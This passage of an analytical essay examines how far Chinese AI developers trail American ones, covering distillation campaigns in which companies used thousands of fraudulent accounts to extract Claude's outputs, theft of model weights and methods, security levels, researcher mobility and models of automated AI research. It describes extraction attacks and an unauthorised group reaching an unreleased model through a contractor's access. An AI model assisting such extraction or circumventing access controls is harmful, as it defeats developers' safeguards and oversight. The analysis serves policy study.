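| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher on all three tests. The smallest still did well on MATH but got little more than a third of R1's score on the harder AIME problems. Its 34% on GPQA is not much better than the 25% it would get by guessing among the four possible answers to each question.

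These scores don't directly measure how much distillation added, because the Qwen models already had some ability in mathematics and science. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the initial training compute on GPQA, and at least a hundred times on MATH. This large difference suggests that distillation is best at passing on narrow skills that are easy to test.

The savings from distillation look smaller across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers had also made other improvements, so distillation reduced the text needed by at most a factor of six. In another example, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a developer's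 compute go several times further, but probably not ten times.

Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Lambert thinks broad reasoning ability usually requires such trial and error at large scale. A follower therefore still needs chips and its own practice tasks.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

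In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly targeted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

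Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion, so MiniMax may have had more than enough to improve its models noticeably. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it would have collected about 1.2 billion tokens. That seems too little to explain much of DeepSeek's success, although the company may have used other American models more heavily.

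That month OpenAI also wrote to the House committee on China, reporting evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

By September, Anthropic's count had grown to five campaigns to distill Claude and almost 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of the exchanges to Alibaba.

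The US government acted on these complaints, cautiously at first. On 22 April, a House committee advanced a bill to create a public list of companies that extract American models' abilities and to authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The next day, the White House released a memo telling federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers and help them improve their defences. The Next Web noted that the memo came without specific sanctions. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* called for further measures to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

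In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy rather than a supplement to it. They believed the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

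### How much distillation explains

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and would benefit from rules that keep those companies away from American models and chips. Anthropic's February report links its accusations to export controls, arguing that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. Only Anthropic has the records behind its counts. SCSP, an American research group that supports action against distillation, describes the figures in its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

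The Chinese government rejects the charge. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to the AP article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and a typical double standard, according to the state broadcaster CRI (2026). In private talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusation as a pretext for new technology controls.

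The complaint about double standards has some basis, because American companies also learn from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. However, Chinese companies released those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. This difference matters for judging who behaved badly, but copying shrinks a lead with or without the leader's permission.

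People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the American government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, who wants to stop distillation campaigns, also thinks they can't fully explain Chinese progress. He points to Chinese companies' published innovations, which American researchers recognise as genuine.

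The timing doesn't fit the official American view very well. SCSP's rough readings of Epoch's index put the gap between the two countries at 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The agencies say distillation has been going on since at least late 2024. But a Chinese model had already passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and the gap grew again in 2025 while the alleged campaigns continued. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported rose about twelvefold between February and September 2026, yet the lag stayed between roughly four and seven months.

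Distillation may still be important. Without it, the Chinese companies might have fallen much further behind. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores alone can't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress was their own and how much came from distillation.

### Homegrown and derived capability

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) proposed splitting Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The rest comes from distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, spies, returning researchers and the help Chinese developers get from using American models. Tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to be able to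 slow down together even without a deal with China, so they ask how large the gap would be if the Americans slowed down. They focus on distillation because it may matter a great deal and is easier to stop than most of the other channels.

A follower can copy only what the leader has already built, so copying alone could bring it very close to the leader but never past it. Copying still makes it easier to get ahead, because a follower that is almost level may need only one good idea of its own.

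A simple calculation shows why the split matters. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead on Epoch's index and gains 14 points a year, while the follower keeps pace by combining its own work with copying. Then all copying stops. The gap a year later depends on how much progress the follower makes alone:

| Follower's own progress in a year | Gap if the leader continues at full speed | Gap if the leader slows to half speed |
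|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 7 points | 0 points |
| 8 points | 11 points | 4 points |
| 4 points | 15 points | 8 points |

If the leader continued at full speed, the lag would grow from about four months to six months in the first row and 13 in the last. If the leader slowed to half speed, the follower that had made most of its progress itself would catch up within a year, while the one that had relied mostly on copying would still fall further behind. Today's lag is the same in all three cases, so the leader can't use it to judge whether slowing down is safe. If copying continued, slowing down would do little to help the leader keep its lead, because even the weakest follower would catch up with most of what the leader had built.

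Nobody knows which row China belongs in, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough guess. Epoch treats a typical follower as having a tenth of the leader's compute. If the leader's effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, as in Fogelson and colleagues' illustration, that follower is about 11 months behind. If distillation quadruples the follower's effective compute, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold, or four and a half months. Ending distillation would then eventually add about seven months to the lag. If distillation only doubles the follower's effective compute, ending it would add about three and a half months.

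These estimates are sensitive to the assumed growth rate, and they assume the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the follower's grew more slowly, the lag would keep increasing. Anthropic's scenario in which the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead assumes action on both chips and distillation.

It is often hard to tell whether a particular achievement depended on copying, because a company can use homegrown chips and still rely on American models for some of its data. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls this the most impressive thing about the model. But according to the Reuters review, Meituan researchers had also worked on a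 project that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate training material for a smaller model.

A developer can also use what it gains from distillation to build capability of its own. A student model keeps what it has learned after its developer loses access to the teacher, and the developer can use it to help with research or to train the next model. Cutting off access therefore slows further progress but doesn't undo earlier gains. However, the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

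If Chinese developers' progress derives mostly from American models, their lag should eventually grow, because American companies tightened access to their models in 2026. Ahmed expected this in late November. But on 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models. This doesn't yet show that the restrictions have failed, because Moonshot may have trained the model on data it collected before they took effect.

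### What a leader can do, and what it costs

A leader can hide its models' full reasoning and show users only a summary. This gives followers less to copy, because a student model trained on the full reasoning can learn each step as well as the result. But customers then find it harder to check how the model reached its answer, and outside researchers lose one way of noticing that it is reasoning badly or deceptively. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop distillation completely. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning from users, and the Shanghai researchers still trained a model on its answers.

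A leader that restricts access loses customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so it gives up that revenue. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because people often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small companies now have more trouble getting access. Each restriction also has to work before copiers collect the model's answers, since the developer can't take those answers back.

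Anthropic is working on ways to make a model's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. This may be difficult, because a clear and complete explanation helps both a customer and a student model.

Withholding a model is a much stronger defence, since rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use. It also has the largest drawbacks, because the leader loses sales that could pay for its next model and the public loses the model's benefits. For example, Firefox's developers had early access to Claude Mythos and used it to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Software makers without access did not get this help. Rivals can also still learn what is possible from the model's announcement.

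Withholding a model also makes the leader's advantage more exclusive. Suppose a rival needs eight months to match a new model on its own, but only four if it can train on the model's answers. If the leader releases the model immediately, the rival catches up after four months, and the public can use the model from the start. If the leader withholds it for six months, the rival needs the full eight, and for the first six nobody outside the company and its chosen partners can use the model.

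A leader that needed five months to turn the model into lasting power would run out of time in the first case but not in the second, when its opponents at home would also have only weaker models. A government that encourages companies to withhold their best models to keep them from China therefore increases the risk that a company will use one against its own country.

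## Theft of models and movement of researchers

Distillation gives a rival only a model's answers. A rival could gain more by obtaining the model's weights, learning the secret methods behind it, or hiring researchers who know those methods. Each would reduce the leader's advantage by a different amount and for a different length of time.

### What weights, secrets and people are worth

Stolen weights are useful immediately. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) points out that recreating a leading model takes enormous computing power, training data and the developer's methods. A thief with the weights needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which might be possible to infer from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

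A rival that steals a model still has to work out how to build the next one. Suppose a rival is six months behind and steals the leader's newest weights on 1 January. It catches up that day. If the theft doesn't speed up the rival's own research, it is three months behind by April and six months behind by July, when its own work has only just reached the level of the stolen model. The benefit has lasted about as long as the original lag. It would last longer if the rival trained its own models on the stolen model's outputs or used the stolen model to help with research.

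RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A stolen algorithmic secret takes longer to help the thief than a stolen model does, but it stays useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A company that had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have improved every model it trained from then on, though the theft itself would not have given it a model.

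The report's growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much time a rival would gain by stealing a leader's methods. Each year, better methods make the same chips about three times as productive and developers use about five times as much training compute, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. If the leader's methods are six months ahead, stealing all of them makes the rival's chips about 1.7 times as productive (the square root of three). That gain equals about two and a half months of growth in effective compute.

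The rival would therefore close less than half of a six-month lag, and only after training a new model. It would also need enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use what it stole. The estimate is an average, and a single breakthrough could be worth much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers them or finds something better.

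A researcher who changes employers can bring along methods and the skill to invent new ones, and that skill stays valuable after the methods are out of date. The move also sets the old employer back more than a theft would, because the employer loses the researcher, whereas it would still have its own copy of any stolen files.

### How secure the leading companies are

RAND's 2024 report introduced the five security levels that many people now use to describe how well a company protects its model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including staff of AI companies and government security specialists. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A company at level 5 could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable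 states, according to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Most frontier developers have promised some protection against theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found security for model weights in 11 of the policies it compared. Two posts on the blog AI Lab Watch matched the companies' plans to RAND's security levels. The first, *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, put OpenAI's plans at about level 2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommended levels 2 to 4, with level 4 for models that could do AI research almost without humans, but the post found no details that made the plans credible. The second, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and concluded that the company wasn't on track to do so in time.

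A later assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. If this is right, they can resist most criminals but not a determined government. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also concludes that the companies aren't on track to withstand a state, but it relies on RAND's 2024 report for this and so adds little evidence about security in 2026. All of these levels are outsiders' estimates.

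*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes two breaches. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, but that is much less valuable than having a copy of its weights, because the developer can cut off access.

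Better models may also make these defences harder to maintain. A commentary on Anthropic's risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that models' hacking ability was the biggest reason for changes in the assessment, including in its appendix on weight security. Yet Anthropic's safety policy had no formal threshold for that ability.

A company's methods are harder to protect than its model weights. It can keep a huge file of weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that leaks through people were highly feasible for every kind of adversary, from amateurs to states. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to explain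 in a conversation.

The report therefore proposes a separate five-level scale for secrets. The lower levels mostly require ordinary good practice. The top two might require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies couldn't manage some of these measures without government help. The measures would also slow research, so if only one company adopted them, it might lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

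### What spying has achieved so far

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential information, but not model weights. The files included material on the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

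In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had meant to benefit two entities under the Chinese government's control. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

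Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case shows that one employee, without much planning, could take a great deal from one of the world's richest technology companies, but it doesn't show that the theft shortened China's lag. It is also a poor guide to how much spying goes on, because undetected thefts don't reach court, and a skilled state operation might never become public.

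Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and concluded that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company, and that the United States would have no lead until those companies were secure. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". In an earlier investigation, insiders had told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

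Outsiders can't check most of this, because it comes largely from anonymous interviews. It also fits poorly with the performance of the Chinese models that people can test, the best of which were four to seven months behind on Epoch's index in the summer of 2026. If Chinese developers had been receiving all American methods as soon as they were invented, and had enough chips to use them, their models should have been closer.

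But a shortage of chips could have kept Chinese developers behind even if they had American developers' secrets. A government could also be running stolen models privately, and its real lag in hacking or military research would then be shorter than the lag seen in public models. The benchmark results are therefore evidence against the claim that theft has already eliminated the American lead in building models, but they are little help in judging whether China has copies of American models.

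Harris and Harris also worry that China could steal an American company's technology when the company is close to superintelligence. In their scenario, China takes what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotages the company, and has its own developers finish the technology. A single theft at that point would matter more than years of slow leakage.

### Researchers who change employers

Max Harms expected American companies to stay close together partly because researchers change jobs and take ideas with them. Many of these companies are based in California, where the law makes this easy. When Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that companies there could legally hire hundreds of a competitor's employees but could not use confidential documents those employees had taken, according to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade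 secrets theft* (2026). OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The dispute is mainly about consumer devices, so it is better evidence of how freely people can change employers than of any lead in AI.

A lawsuit between two frontier developers shows how little a company can do when its researchers leave. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, citing eight employees who had moved there at about the same time.

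The judge first dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs (Brittain, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026). In June, she dismissed it for good, ruling that asking new employees about their past work doesn't amount to encouraging them to steal (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). A company can therefore learn a lot from a competitor's former staff without breaking the law.

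Even a strong legal case may take too long to protect a lead of a few months. Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos over departing employees in 2022 and settled in 2024, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Almost two years passed between Ding's first indictment and his conviction. Penalties may still deter people. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who later worked for Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing self-driving car secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

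Anthropic is the clearest example of departing researchers catching up with their former employer. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and by the summer of 2024 its Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than OpenAI's models on Epoch's index. The founders had experience from OpenAI, but they still needed about three years and a great deal of money and computing power.

Meta had less success with hiring. In 2025, it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other competitors by offering them exceptionally large pay packages. More than a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only American companies measurably ahead of the best Chinese developer on Epoch's index, though the new researchers may have stopped Meta from falling further behind.

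People clearly move between American companies more easily than between the United States and China, but it is less clear that this brings the American companies closer in capability. On Epoch's index in September 2026, Google and xAI scored no closer to Anthropic than China's Moonshot and Alibaba did, even though the two American companies had far better access to Anthropic's former employees.

One explanation is that researchers often move towards the leader. The employees xAI complained about had gone to a company with better models, which would tend to widen the gap between the two companies. Followers catch up through hiring only if enough researchers move from the leader to them. To attract those researchers, a follower may have to offer more pay or freedom to make up for its weaker models.

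Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. By his account, migration between the two countries mainly helps the United States stay ahead, although researchers who go home can take American methods with them.

Harris and Harris report that a large share of the researchers at leading American companies are Chinese nationals, and they fear that China's government could pressure some of them. Excluding these researchers might prevent some leaks, but it would also deprive the companies of many skilled people, some of whom would probably go to work for Chinese competitors.

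### If AI systems do the research

People who expect leads to last can object that most of these leaks depend on humans. As Bostrom pointed out, a project run by AI systems might leak less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support this with their finding that the risk of a leak generally rises with the number of people who work with a secret. The few employees who did leave would also have less to offer. If research were moving ten times as fast as today, a researcher who had been away for six months would be as out of date as one who has been away for about five years is now.

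Automating research would therefore make hiring matter less to a developer's lead, but it would make stolen weights much more valuable. Today, a thief who takes a model still needs good researchers to build the next one. If the stolen model could do the research itself, the thief would gain that ability too, and could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor, which might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Suppose that on 1 January the competitor steals a model that can do AI research, and both sides then rely on AI researchers. By July, the competitor is about three months behind, instead of six as in the earlier example. The lag grows back to six months just over a year after the theft. If the competitor stole another model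 before then, it would be level again.

If AI automates research, leaks might become rarer but larger. A company could keep a long lead for months and lose nearly all of it in a day, much as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. A state with only one good chance to steal a model would have a reason to wait until the model could do AI research.

The leader would need its best security by that time. Google DeepMind's plan recommends roughly level 4 for models that can do AI research almost without humans, but protection against a state's top-priority operations requires level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strongest protections could take years to prepare, so a company that started preparing them only when its models reached that stage might be too late.

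Strict secrecy also makes it easier for a small group to misuse a lead. When thousands of employees know what the newest model can do, some may object or warn the public if the company's leaders use it to gain power. Limiting that knowledge to a few dozen people gives a foreign government fewer people to recruit, but it also means the leaders have fewer people to persuade or keep quiet.

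## Whether automated AI research widens a lead

If AI systems do the research, the developer with the best model also has the best researchers, and can use them to build an even better model. Amadori and colleagues describe a strong version of this, in which AI systems alone set the pace of progress and the leader's advantage can only grow, at an increasing rate. Even a small lead would then become insurmountable. But followers would be automating their research too, and might get the same benefits a few months later.

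### A leader and a follower on the same path

Suppose that two developers improve along the same path and the follower is six months behind. It helps to count progress in months of work at the current pace, so the leader is now at 0 and the follower at −6. As long as both keep that pace, the follower stays six months of progress behind. If progress is exponential, the ratio between them also stays the same. For example, if each developer's methods become twice as efficient every six months, the leader's are always twice as efficient as the follower's:

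ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(6 ÷ 6) = 2

Now suppose the leader builds a model that makes its progress ten times as fast, and the follower builds an equally good model six months later. In those six months the leader makes what would have been five years of progress at the old pace, so its methods are then about 1,000 times as efficient as the follower's. After that the gap stays the same size, because both developers are moving at the same speed. Bostrom's example of a six-month lead works in much the same way.

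If both developers instead get the speed-up on the same day, perhaps because they buy the same AI system from a third company, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of progress. That amount took six months at the old pace, and the follower now covers it in 18 days. The gap widens only while the leader has the speed-up and the follower doesn't.

Progress might also stop at a ceiling. The leader would reach it first, and the follower would reach it six months later, closing the gap.

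Leaks shrink the gap more gradually. If the leader speeds up tenfold and 10% of the gap leaks to the follower each month, the follower can automate its own research after 2.4 months instead of six. The gap peaks at 24 months of progress at the old pace and then falls. The table shows the gap in each case, in the same unit.

| Months after the leader's change | Steady progress | Tenfold speed-up | Tenfold speed-up with leaks | Ceiling |
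|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 33 | 22 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | 17 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 60 | 9 | 0 |

Leaks help this follower so much because its own research is as good as the leader's. A weaker follower may need leaks just to keep up. If its own research is only 40% as fast as the leader's, and 10% of the gap leaks each month, it stays six months behind at the old pace, since 0.4 + 0.1 × 6 = 1. Once both have sped up tenfold, the leader makes 10 months of progress at the old pace each month, and the follower's own research supplies 4. Leaks have to supply the other 6, so at 10% a month the gap must grow to 60 months of progress at the old pace. An equal follower that received no leaks would end up just as far behind. But if leaks also sped up tenfold, the weaker follower's gap would stay at six months of progress at the old pace.

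It therefore matters a lot whether leaks keep pace with research. Kokotajlo doubted that they would, but they might if AI systems could work out a rival's methods from its products or steal them.

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds a more detailed model of this kind. It assumes that about 11% of the gap leaks to the follower each month and that a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from these leaks. Progress accelerates gradually. The leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind on this path would trail by about 6% of the distance at the start and about 70% at the end. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, drawing partly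 on the AI Futures Project's work, and did not estimate them from data.

### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

A tenfold speed-up could be a single jump to a faster but steady pace of progress. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added chips. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson (2025), describes two opposing forces. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

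Which force is stronger depends on the returns to research, usually written r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates.

To see why, suppose software has just become twice as efficient, so the same chips do twice as much research each month. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, and therefore takes just as long as the last one. If r is greater than 1, it needs less than twice as much and takes less time. In general:

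time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

This also determines what happens to a lead. In the table, the leader's first doubling after automation takes two months, the follower automates its research six months after the leader, and nothing leaks.

| r | Leader's second doubling takes | Leader completes ten doublings in | Follower has then completed |
|---|---|---|---|
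| 2 | 1.4 months | 6.6 months | 0.3 doublings |
| 1.25 | 1.7 months | 12 months | 3.2 doublings |
| 1 | 2 months | 20 months | 7 doublings |
| 0.8 | 2.4 months | 49 months | 9.4 doublings |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 170 years | almost 10 doublings |

The claim that a gap can only grow is right for the first two rows, at least until progress approaches some limit. When r is 1, the gap widens to three doublings and stays there. Before automation, efficiency doubled every six months, so a six-month lag meant a gap of one doubling. When r is 0.8, the gap widens to 2.6 doublings by the time the follower automates, then shrinks to 0.6 by the end. The follower is then closer in efficiency than it was before automation, though still six months behind.

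Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. One study they use found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, though the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running models fell faster, partly because hardware got cheaper. Overall, they estimate that software efficiency doubles about every 6 months. Because the number of researchers seems to have grown more slowly than efficiency, they conclude that r is probably greater than 1.

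The main weakness of this comparison is that researchers also had more computing power every year. If the extra chips produced some of the improvements, the figures overstate the researchers' contribution, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less. The efficiency figures also understate that contribution in one respect, because they leave out some improvements made after a model's initial training, and new abilities that are hard to express as efficiency gains.

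### How fast and how far it could go

Eth and Davidson expect a large speed-up as soon as AI can do all the research, even before the feedback builds up. The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years that number could reach many millions. But the first models able to do the research might be slow. If they need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

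One rough guess is that efficiency might double every month or two after automation, instead of every six months. Progress would then be three to six times as fast, so a six-month lag would equal the software progress that previously took 18 to 36 months.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the outcome as depending on the initial speed-up, on r, and on how much more efficient software can become before it approaches physical or mathematical limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A six-month lag would equal a year and a half of progress if the average pace were three years of progress per year, and five years if it were ten, as in the tenfold example above.

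These probabilities assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, and they rest on judgements about quantities that nobody can yet measure. Still, they show that people can take the feedback seriously and think a six-month lag is unlikely to lead to a gap of five years or more.

### Experiments, human work and training time

Automated AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. If chips for experiments are scarce, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace computing power. In their main model it can do so quite easily, and progress could accelerate without many more chips. In another version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier-scale experiments, it can hardly replace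 computing power at all. Their data are limited, and both results come from much the same evidence, so the question remains open.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less well if an idea can be tested only at full scale, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to train bigger models. In that case, the lead would depend more on who has the most chips than on who automates first.

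People may also slow research down if AI can't do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that makes AI labour cheaper from progress that lets AI do tasks only humans could do before. Cheaper labour helps less and less if the human tasks remain. If people still have to do 10% of the work at their ordinary speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if enough copies of the AI are running to finish the rest instantly. Going faster would require AI to take over more of the work or make people faster at their part.

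Training time also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. If each new model takes three months to train, a leader with a six-month lead can complete only two generations before the follower reaches the point where the leader started. Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten training runs as their methods improve, because a model that needs half as much computation can finish training in half the time on the same chips. Developers would get each model sooner, but it would be a smaller improvement on the last.

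In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his modelling for the AI Futures Project to consider a rule that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a better model for AI research. Even if the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would postpone full automation of AI research by only about two months. AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but in this model a delay of months slows the feedback between better AI and faster AI research without stopping it.

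### METR's measurement at Anthropic

AI is already speeding up research at one leading developer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They had spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models.

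Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

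Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believed that it knew useful things its rivals didn't, but outsiders can learn little from that about how many months of lead those secrets provide.

In the simple model, if the leader's speed doubled and the follower hadn't sped up yet, a six-month lag would equal a year of progress at the earlier pace. METR studied only Anthropic from the inside, so it couldn't establish whether rivals had sped up too. When it added other developers' models to the analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the drop other than Anthropic pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models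 less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

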